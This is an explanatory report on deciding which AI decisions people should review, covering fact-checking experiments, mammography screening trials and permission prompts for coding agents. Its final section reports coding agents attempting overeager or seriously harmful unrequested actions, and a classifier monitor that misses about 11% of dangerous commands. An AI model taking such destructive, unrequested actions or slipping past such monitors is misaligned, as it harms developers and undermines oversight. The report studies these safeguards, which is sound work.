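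Correcting the excessive weight people put on their own evidence would raise accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting the slightly low weight they put on the AI's would raise it by only 0.1. The professional radiologists in the earlier study had exponents of 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.87 for their own, so their main problem was distrust of the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, the two groups would need different training, but automating the cases where the AI is confident would avoid both mistakes.

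### Why the prediction added little

Showing people the AI's prediction made no significant difference on the uncertain statements (74.9% against 74.7%). A probability between 33% and 69% is of little use to a person, and *V*(*x*) is nearly flat over that range: it is 62% at a probability of 50% and 64% at 57%.

The researchers also calculated that the best possible formula for combining each person's answer with the AI's prediction would be 75.3% accurate, barely above the 74.9% from the best policy. Deciding who should handle each statement therefore already provided nearly all the benefit of having both a person and an AI.

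That conclusion applies to an AI that gives only a number. A tool that also supplied a source or pointed to a specific doubt might help people more on uncertain statements.

### Taking people off the routine cases

People still look at the routine cases under selective friction, and doing so reduced accuracy in this experiment. The table groups the statements by the AI's three levels and uses estimates from the first round.

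| AI's prediction | AI alone is right | Person who sees it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Likely false (24% on average) | 76% | 73% |
| Uncertain (57%) | 57% | 64% |
| Likely true (81%) | 81% | 79% |

People changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right when they reviewed statements the AI was confident about. Asking them to check these statements less carefully saves some time but still lets them overrule the AI, whereas automating the checks removes both the effort and the overruling.

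Giving fact-checkers only the uncertain claims also means that nobody sees the AI's confident errors. By a rough calculation, the AI was wrong on about 15% of the statements it settled alone. People would have caught some of these errors but introduced a larger number of new ones. That justifies leaving these statements to the AI only if a missed error and a false alarm do equal harm. If a missed error is much worse, the designer should compare expected harm instead of accuracy, and may then want people to see more of the confident cases.

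The reviewers were also amateurs who spent less than a minute on each statement. Experts, or people with information the AI lacks, could have a higher *V*(*x*), and the rule would then give them more cases. An organization needs to measure *V*(*x*) for its own staff before it takes work away from them.

People who no longer handle routine cases may lose the skill they need for difficult ones. Their accuracy would then fall below the *V*(*x*) measured at the start. The experiment was too short to test this, since the typical first-round participant finished in 44 minutes. One precaution is to give people some cases the AI is confident about, for practice, and keep the AI's decision unless a second reviewer agrees to change it.

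The objection about accountability is harder to answer with accuracy figures. Some people will want a human to make the final decision, and Agarwal and colleagues accept that this may rule out automation. In their results, having people decide everything lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points and took more than twice as much human time. A reviewer's signature provides little accountability if she barely looked at the case. Naming someone to answer for the thresholds, the audits and the appeals may provide more, though it won't satisfy a law that requires human involvement in each decision.

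### What a better AI leaves for people

In 2026, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model at the time, which could search the web. It was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best policy would send 13.9% of the statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided every case while seeing the model's predictions, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

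These forecasts assume that people respond to the newer model's probabilities as participants responded to GPT-4o's in 2024. The model may also be more accurate than measured, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

### How well confidence finds errors

A person can correct an AI's error only if the rule sends her that case and she knows better than the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and 420 non-experts. The questions covered general knowledge, science, long documents and detecting deceptive AI behavior.

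On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for choosing between them based on confidence was right 69.3% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the AI alone. The majority human answer was right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule could have improved accuracy by almost nine percentage points.

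The AI's low confidence was also a poor reason to hand a question to a person. On 122 questions where the AI was least confident, individual people were right 28.4% of the time without help, compared with 37.7% for the AI. A confidence threshold would have sent these questions to people and made the answers worse. The rule based on *V*(*x*) avoids this because it compares the AI with the person who would replace it.

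Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy on these questions to 38.3%. Most of the improvement came where the AI's main answer was right (17.4 points). Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People seem to have gained much more from adopting good suggestions than from catching bad ones.

AUROC is a common measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. Xu and colleagues found an AUROC of 81% on 191 mixed questions. Part of that score may reflect the AI's ability to tell easy types of question from hard ones.

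The AUROC was about 50% on 306 transcripts where the task was to say whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one set of these transcripts, the AI doing this task was wrong about 40% of the time but remained confident. Recalibrating such confidence scores would not show which answers to check.

Newer results also vary widely between models. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 "decision models" in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. These models return a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. Among answers with a stated probability of at least 90%, the error rate ranged from 1.7% to 12.8%, depending on the model. A hospital that switched models but kept its 90% threshold could therefore let through several times as many errors.

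Errors among very confident answers are especially hard to find. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that two small open models gave with at least 95% confidence. The best signal for detecting errors had an AUROC of 69% to 73%. Withholding the most doubtful fifth of these answers raised accuracy on the rest by only about 3 to 5.5 points.

### Escalation with a guaranteed error rate

An organization can set its threshold by having experts check the AI's work instead of trusting the AI's scores. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) develops such a method for a system in which one model writes an answer and a second scores it from 0 to 1. If the score is too low, the first model tries again, up to a set number of attempts. An answer that passes goes out without human review. If no answer passes, the task goes to an expert.

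Each candidate rule combines a minimum score with a maximum number of attempts. Before the system goes into use, experts check a sample of the answers that would pass. For each rule, the method then calculates how likely it would be to find so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit:

*p* = Pr(Binomial(answers checked, error limit) ≤ errors found)

Suppose the limit is 5% and experts find no errors in 100 answers. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding none would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, which is low enough to approve a rule that uses all ten attempts. If experts found one error, the chance of finding at most one would be 3.7%, which is usually too high. The threshold is strict because the method tests 30 rules at once, and one could pass by luck. Among the approved rules, the method picks the one that releases the most answers. The chance that this rule exceeds the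 limit is at most 10%.

Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about financial reports, with an error limit of 5%.

| Rule | Answers released without review | Released answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.90 three times in a row | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| Score of at least 0.95 five times in a row | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Score of 1.00 three times in a row | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Chosen after 1,000 expert checks | 2.5% | 1.2% |
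| Chosen after 5,000 expert checks | 24.2% | 1.2% |

Relying on high scores alone either exceeded the limit or released almost nothing. Expert checks solved that problem but took considerable time. If a check takes as long as the later review it replaces, an office recovers the time spent on 5,000 checks only after about 20,700 further questions. The method therefore suits offices that handle the same kind of task in large numbers.

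Repeated attempts can make high scores less reliable. On a harder subset of the questions, 13.5% of the answers that scored at least 0.90 on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that first reached that score later. With a 5% limit, the method approved no rule for these questions in any of 30 trials, even after 800 expert checks. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) similarly describes a system that settled between 33% and 66% of the questions in one broad exam, depending on how much error the user allowed, but none in two other sets of questions. It was right on at least 95% of the exam questions it settled.

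### Inputs unlike the ones experts checked

The guarantee covers only tasks from the same source as the sample, handled by the same models, so it does not extend to a new type of financial report or an updated model. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had small open models choose from lists of options after changing the inputs. Some inputs covered new topics, and others had no right answer among the options.

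The researchers had set confidence thresholds on earlier data to keep errors among the accepted answers below 10%. On changed inputs, the error rate exceeded 10% in 5 to 15 of 27 tests. A score that combined several signs of uncertainty reduced this to between 3 and 5 tests. Larger models might do better, but Saeed and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee an error rate for a previously unseen kind of change.

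Calibration can still be reasonably accurate without a guarantee. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a method was calibrated on some languages and tested on others. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 8 points, compared with 14 for the models' token probabilities.

Flagging every unusual input is less reliable than it seems. Saeed and colleagues measured how far each input lay from familiar examples and found that distance was a poor guide to error. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and some knowledge questions that looked familiar got confident wrong answers. Using distance to choose the threshold made little difference.

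Monitoring the overall mix of answers worked better for one kind of change, a shift in how often each option was correct. A test that compared the model's recent answers with their usual mix detected 95% to 99% of the shifts the researchers introduced, which confidence scores had missed. An insurance office that saw storm damage jump from 10% to 30% of the AI's proposed categories in one week could have handlers study a random sample of that week's confident claims, even if none were flagged.

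## Breast scans read twice only when the AI sees high risk

A Swedish breast-screening trial tested a more cautious arrangement than selective automation. A radiologist read every scan, and the trial used the AI only to select which scans a second radiologist would also read.

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. This blanket effort takes a lot of radiologists' time to find few cancers, since only about 5 women in 1,000 have one that screening can detect. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women to either this usual care or reading directed by an AI. It therefore compares blanket with targeted effort, on a much larger scale than any of the laboratory experiments. However, the effort it targets is a second person's reading rather than an extra step for the first person.

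### The score and the cut-off

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and reports on the first 80,000 women. A commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that roughly a tenth of scans would get each score. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10. The second radiologist could see the first one's conclusion, which is normal practice in that part of Sweden.

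Radiologists knew each scan's AI risk score when they opened it. On scans scored 8 to 10, the AI could also mark suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to read the scan without the marks first. The AI also flagged the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists were told to recall those women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women didn't. Before a session, each radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read. The table covers the AI group in the interim report, except for 306 scans that the program failed to score.

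| AI score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of the scans scored 10, and they contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. The 85% figure overstates how well the cut-off detects cancer because it excludes cancers that everybody missed. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10, but only 45% of those diagnosed between screenings had.

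High risk, rather than low confidence, triggers the second reading. Even among scans with a score of 10, only 7% led to a cancer diagnosis, so a well-calibrated AI would be fairly sure that any one of those women did not have cancer. Among the riskiest 1% as a whole, the figure was 28%, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.85. That is still too low for the lender's rule, which flags only cases above 0.9. A much lower threshold makes sense in screening because missing a cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary second reading.

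### Fewer readings and more cancers

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Its main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one.

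| | Two radiologists, no AI | Readers assigned by AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity of screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity of screening | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and the improvement was statistically significant. Specificity is the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, and the AI group had no more false alarms. The first row comes from the trial's second report, published in 2025. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews that report alongside the other two.

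The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers aimed to show that the AI arrangement would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded.

In the interim report, radiologists also made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (46,345 compared with 83,231). Lång and colleagues did not time the readings, but they estimate that at a typical 50 scans an hour, the difference would amount to 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

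The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret because sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening as a success, whether or not finding it helps the patient. Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Since the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with nearly the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers found in the AI group would presumably have stayed hidden until a later screening or never caused symptoms. Finding the former early may save a life, but finding the latter leads to needless treatment.

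In the interim report, radiologists found 41 more cancers in the AI group, and 22 of those were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some such cancers never become dangerous. But in the final results, the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers at stage T2 or above (38 against 48), which usually means a tumour larger than 20 mm. Gommers and colleagues report those counts without a statistical test. Sánchez points out that none of the three reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

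### What the targeting contributed

Nearly all of the reduction in work came from giving a second reading only to scans the AI rated as high risk. In the interim report, 36,815 scans went to one radiologist instead of two, and the total number of readings fell by 36,886.

The extra cancers can't have come from assigning second readers better. No scan got more readers than under usual care, and 92% got fewer, which should, if anything, lower detection. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found double reading detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or roughly a tenth more. If a second reader would have added a tenth to the 36 cancers that single readers found, using one reader for those scans missed about four cancers among 40,000 women. The AI's scores and marks must then account for offsetting those four as well as for the 41 extra.

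Under the same assumption, and at 50 scans an hour, a second radiologist would have needed about 1,000 hours to find each additional cancer among scans scored 1 to 7. The figure is about 42 hours for scores 8 and 9, and about 3 hours for a score of 10. These estimates are crude, because cancers in low-scoring scans may be harder to see and a second reader may add more there. Still, they suggest that most of the effort in double reading every scan goes to scans where it achieves almost nothing, and that a hospital with more staff might reasonably have two people read scans scored 8 and 9.

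It is much less clear how the scores and marks raised detection. A mark can show a radiologist a spot she had overlooked. A score of 10 can make her search harder, or make her readier to recall a woman over a doubtful finding. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists who knew the score to miss fewer cancers in high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones, and they designed the trial to take advantage of that bias. If radiologists did search harder when the score was high, some of the gain came from closer reading of high-risk scans, even though none came from reserving the second reader for them.

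The instruction about the riskiest 1% could also have raised detection, though radiologists did not follow it automatically. They recalled 189 of the 490 women with that flag, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

Separating these causes would take more groups, such as one in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's help, and one in which the AI's score decided how many radiologists read each scan but none of them saw the score or the AI's marks. The closest evidence comes from AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review from September 2026, reports that radiologists in the study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, and did not recall significantly more women with it. AI support can evidently raise detection even when it isn't used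 to choose which scans get a second reading.

### A second look when the radiologist and the AI disagree

PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023, tested a design closer to friction in the strict sense (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read every scan, and one or both could choose to use viewing software with built-in AI.

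The software tagged scans as "normal" if the AI rated them clearly unsuspicious, as it did for 59% of scans in the AI group. It also had a "safety net" for scans the AI rated highly suspicious. The radiologist first read such a scan without help. If she called it normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. She then had to accept or reject the suggestion.

This alert resembles cognitive forcing designs in which people answer before they see the AI's assessment, but it interrupts them only when the two assessments differ. The alert's results for the 260,739 women in the AI group are below.

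| Step | Number of scans |
|---|---|
| AI considered the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had called it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed her assessment | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

The alert appeared on about one scan in 117, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The median reading time for safety-net scans was 99 seconds. If each of the 2,233 alerts took that long, radiologists spent about 18 minutes on alerts for every cancer diagnosed, not counting follow-up tests.

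Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone unnoticed. That may be slightly too strong, since the other radiologist might have caught a few of them. No one yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected, but the researchers plan to find out by following the women for two to three years.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with the AI (6.7 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it), and recalls did not increase. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000, so the alert could explain most of the difference. As in Sweden, many of the extra cancers were in situ (0.6 of the additional 1.0 per 1,000), and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant.

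PRAIM's lack of randomisation matters more than usual because radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI software. Some used it for scans tagged normal and then switched to their old software for the rest, so the comparison group had a disproportionate share of cancers. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. Their result held up under several alternative methods, but unlike the Swedish result, it depends on the correction. Vara, which makes the software, also took part in the research.

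### Scans that the AI tagged as normal

A "normal" tag could make radiologists less careful, much as a missing warning makes some readers believe a headline. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. But most tagged scans were probably easy, and the researchers couldn't time readings done without the AI software.

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal, or 13 per 100,000. The AI had also assessed the comparison group's scans, which allows a rough check on whether radiologists in the AI group missed any cancers because they were less careful. In that comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI considered normal, or 23 per 100,000. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

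Radiologists may have relaxed when they saw a tag, but they may also have switched to their old software when a tagged scan looked odd. They do not seem to have been less suspicious of tagged scans in general, since in both groups they sent about 5% of the scans that the AI classified as normal for group discussion. Even on the most pessimistic interpretation, the tags led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, while the alerts led them to find 204.

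None of these counts include cancers that the AI and the radiologists both missed. Those will appear only as interval cancers or at the next screening.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the effect of selective automation, in which nobody would have read the scans tagged normal. Readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while the detection rate would have been 16.7% above the comparison group's instead of 17.6%. As with the fact-checkers, people who reviewed the AI's confident cases corrected a few errors and added a larger number of false alarms. But here the corrected errors were missed cancers, and without the radiologists' review, 20 women would have been diagnosed later.

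### Cancers that the software did not mark

Results for unmarked scans are more worrying in reader studies. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had 10 experienced readers from the UK's breast screening programme examine 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with marks from a commercial program. On the 14 cancers the program failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

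Eye tracking suggests that the readers searched those scans a little less actively, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with the large drop in detection, so the readers may mainly have changed how they judged what they saw.

Another result supports this. On 14 healthy scans that the program had marked by mistake, readers did better with the marks than without them, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these scans, on which the marks carried suspicion scores of 35% or less. Six of the 10 readers wrongly picked out an area on it without AI, but only two did with the marks. The low scores may have reassured them. Or readers may simply have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would produce both changes. The study can't rule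 that out because everyone did the round without AI first.

An earlier experiment tested wrong advice instead of missing marks. Sánchez recounts that in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

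Both studies used far more AI errors than radiologists see in practice. In the British study, 14 of the 60 cases were unmarked cancers. According to *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2024 review of older studies, Transpara missed cancers in about 0.12% of scans in real screening when the cut-off was a score of 9. Sánchez concludes that such experiments show that the software's mistakes can mislead radiologists, but not how large the effect is in routine work.

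In the Swedish trial, single readers found six cancers among the scans scored 1 to 7, which never carried marks. If they caught only 39% of the cancers in those scans, about 15 were present. Readers who caught 71% would have found about 11. The loss would be five cancers among 40,000 women, compared with a gain of 41 in the whole group. So MASAI could have had an effect as strong as the one in the British study without it outweighing the benefit.

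In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 screening radiologists read mammograms with and without an AI. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported that the AI made them more accurate and helped them focus more on suspicious areas.

In the January 2026 study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers who were given a wrong first reading had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision when that reading came from an AI rather than a person. This suggests that radiologists can be quite sceptical of an AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because at the chosen threshold it raised more false alarms.

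Marks in the wrong place are a separate problem. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, from August 2026, examined 46 interval cancers on a three-dimensional form of mammography. An AI had marked the right spot in 16 of them and the wrong spot in 11. The inspectors of chocolate molds often cleared a faulty mold after checking a misplaced box, and a radiologist could make the same mistake. Better reading could not have caught all of these cancers, though, because radiologists saw no sign of cancer on 19 of the 46 scans even when they looked back.

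### How screening differs from everyday AI use

In MASAI, a specialist still gave every unflagged scan a full reading, so relaxing meant looking a little less closely. But someone who asks a chatbot about a contract or a rash and sees no flag can skip checking the answer altogether, and often nobody else will check it.

The radiologists were also unusually good at checking the AI's work. Of the 16 in the trial, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 scans a year. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The radiologists could judge the AI's marks by looking at the image, whereas the laypeople who answered medical questions in the highlighting study had no similar way to check.

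The AI had one narrow task, and its developers had tested it on many old scans with known outcomes. The researchers could therefore estimate how many cancers would fall below a cut-off before they removed any second readers. This kind of test is much harder for a general chatbot because it answers questions of every kind.

Screening programmes also find out about their mistakes, because a missed cancer is usually found eventually and Swedish doctors report it to a registry. The researchers monitored the recall rate throughout the trial and could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The insurance office has no similar way to find its mistakes unless it audits its unflagged claims.

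Even in screening, these results come from the first years of use. MASAI took place at a single reading centre with one AI system and one make of X-ray machine, and Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists might come to rely on the AI too much. A colonoscopy study could be an early sign of this problem. Sánchez describes the study, which followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they still did without AI. The study had no comparison group, so another change over those months may explain the drop.

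## Approval prompts in coding agents

A coding agent takes an instruction such as "fix the login page", then reads files, edits code and runs commands on the developer's computer, sometimes for hours. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally required developers to approve nearly every step that could change something, much as a radiologist in the Swedish trial read every scan, however low its AI score. Since August 2026, most of those steps have gone ahead by default without anyone seeing them first.

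*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that agents give developers two things to check, the code and the actions the agent takes while producing it. Developers can review the code later, but for some actions a later review would be too late. Deleting a customer database, for example, does immediate harm and may leave no trace in the code. Permission prompts therefore ask the developer to allow or refuse such actions before the agent takes them.

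### From a click per command to an automatic check

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every file edit and every command. Prompts depended on the type of action rather than the risk of the specific action, so running a project's tests could bring up the same kind of prompt as deleting a folder. For commands, this was close to blanket friction, but the friction was light because one click was enough to continue.

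Auto mode replaces most approval clicks with a classifier, a second AI model that reviews actions before they run. Anthropic released it as an option in March 2026. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company has since extended the default to every plan, with some exceptions, such as organizations set up to comply with the US health privacy law.

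Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the tool checks before they run. The agent needs no approval to read files, or to edit files inside the project folder, since developers can review those edits later in the project's version history. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which receives the developer's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's reasons for them, so those reasons can't influence its decision. The classifier allows safe actions and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the developer's own systems. For example, it lets the agent install software that the project already lists as a requirement, but blocks mass deletions in cloud storage and changes to a live website.

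The classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and errs on the side of blocking. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second, slower stage rechecks only the blocked actions, which cut that share to 0.4%.

Even that rate would produce many pointless prompts, because dangerous actions are rare. In the same early tests, the classifier stopped 83% of 52 overeager actions that Claude had really attempted. If 10 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, at these rates it would block about 8 of them along with about 40 harmless actions, so only about 17% of the blocked actions would be dangerous. If each block led to a prompt, developers would again be approving mostly harmless actions.

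The classifier therefore sends a blocked action back to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds a safer way to continue. In selective automation, as the fact-checkers experienced it, doubtful cases went to a person. In auto mode, they mostly go back to the AI. The documentation from Anthropic lists the main occasions on which a person still has to answer:

- The developer has asked for a plan, and the agent needs approval before starting on it.
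- The developer has written a rule that requires a prompt for certain commands, such as publishing code.
- The classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in one session.
- The agent wants to read a file outside the project folder for the first time.

Anthropic also recommends that developers review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What approval had come to mean

Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would have approved the same share if 97% of the proposed commands were fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless.

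Many developers used their settings to avoid approval prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let almost any command run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In a much smaller sample, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of 16 agent users chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only 3 read them carefully. The sessions in which developers avoided prompts had neither a human check nor an automatic one.

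*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the incidents. Prompts that showed the command but not what it would do to the files contributed to 31. Even a developer who read such a prompt carefully might have been unable to judge it.

Users rejected plans much more often, 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this to mean that people scrutinize plans more closely, which is plausible, since a plan is written in ordinary language and appears once, before the work begins. But the two rejection rates measure different things. The button for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the developer say what to change, so many rejections are probably requests for a revision. They show that people have opinions about plans, but not that they find the mistakes in them. Even the forced questions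 that Ghosh and colleagues tested did not clearly help people find mistakes.

### One dangerous command in each session

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

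The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that testers let through 800 of the commands the classifier blocked and refused 6 that it allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
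| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person had also reviewed every command, the person and the classifier together would have stopped 943 (89.6%), up from 937 (89.0%) with the classifier alone. People caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The missed commands seem to have looked harmless to people too, which makes human review a weaker backstop than its overall success rate suggests. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the testers saw, so a few commands could account for much of this difference.

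Assuming, for illustration, 30 prompts per session and eight seconds per prompt, a person would spend four minutes per session on approvals. Over 1,053 sessions, that would come to 70 hours, or nearly 12 hours for each of the six additional dangerous commands caught. Every session in the study contained a dangerous command. If only one session in 100 did, each additional catch would take about 1,170 hours.

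The calculation assumes prompts are reviewed as these testers reviewed them, which was mostly by clicking out of habit. A careful reviewer who caught 70% of dangerous commands, the rate assumed in the earlier examples, would have stopped about 81 of the 116 that the classifier missed. But at two minutes per prompt, she would have spent an hour of each session on approvals. Few developers would accept that for ordinary work, but some might for a bank's payment system.

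Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest measurement so far of approval fatigue. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the low refusal rate, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in the session.

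The participants may have been less careful than developers usually are, since they were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, though they didn't know what the evaluation was about. These biases may not cancel out, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that a moderate error in either direction wouldn't change which check did better.

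Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each one. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers developers' own work. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or kind of task, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

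All of this evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns its own product. Outside firms have also tested the classifier, and Anthropic used some of their findings to strengthen it. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

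Anthropic says that for someone who approves every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Its experiment and usage data both compare the classifier with a prompt on nearly every command. Neither includes a design in which people see only a few prompts, chosen for their risk, as selective friction would suggest.

### Fewer prompts, about as many refusals

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came closer to testing that design. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

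One group had to approve or refuse every action. An AI model chose in advance which actions needed a prompt for a second group. A third group wrote its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Prompt on every action | Prompts chosen by a model | Prompts set by the user's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
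| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Seconds spent, including writing rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The model's ten prompts included all seven unrequested actions, a flag sensitivity of 100% and a flag precision of 70%. People spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, though the actions left for them to decide were probably harder. Yet they refused slightly fewer of the unrequested actions than people who saw all 18 prompts, a difference that could easily be chance.

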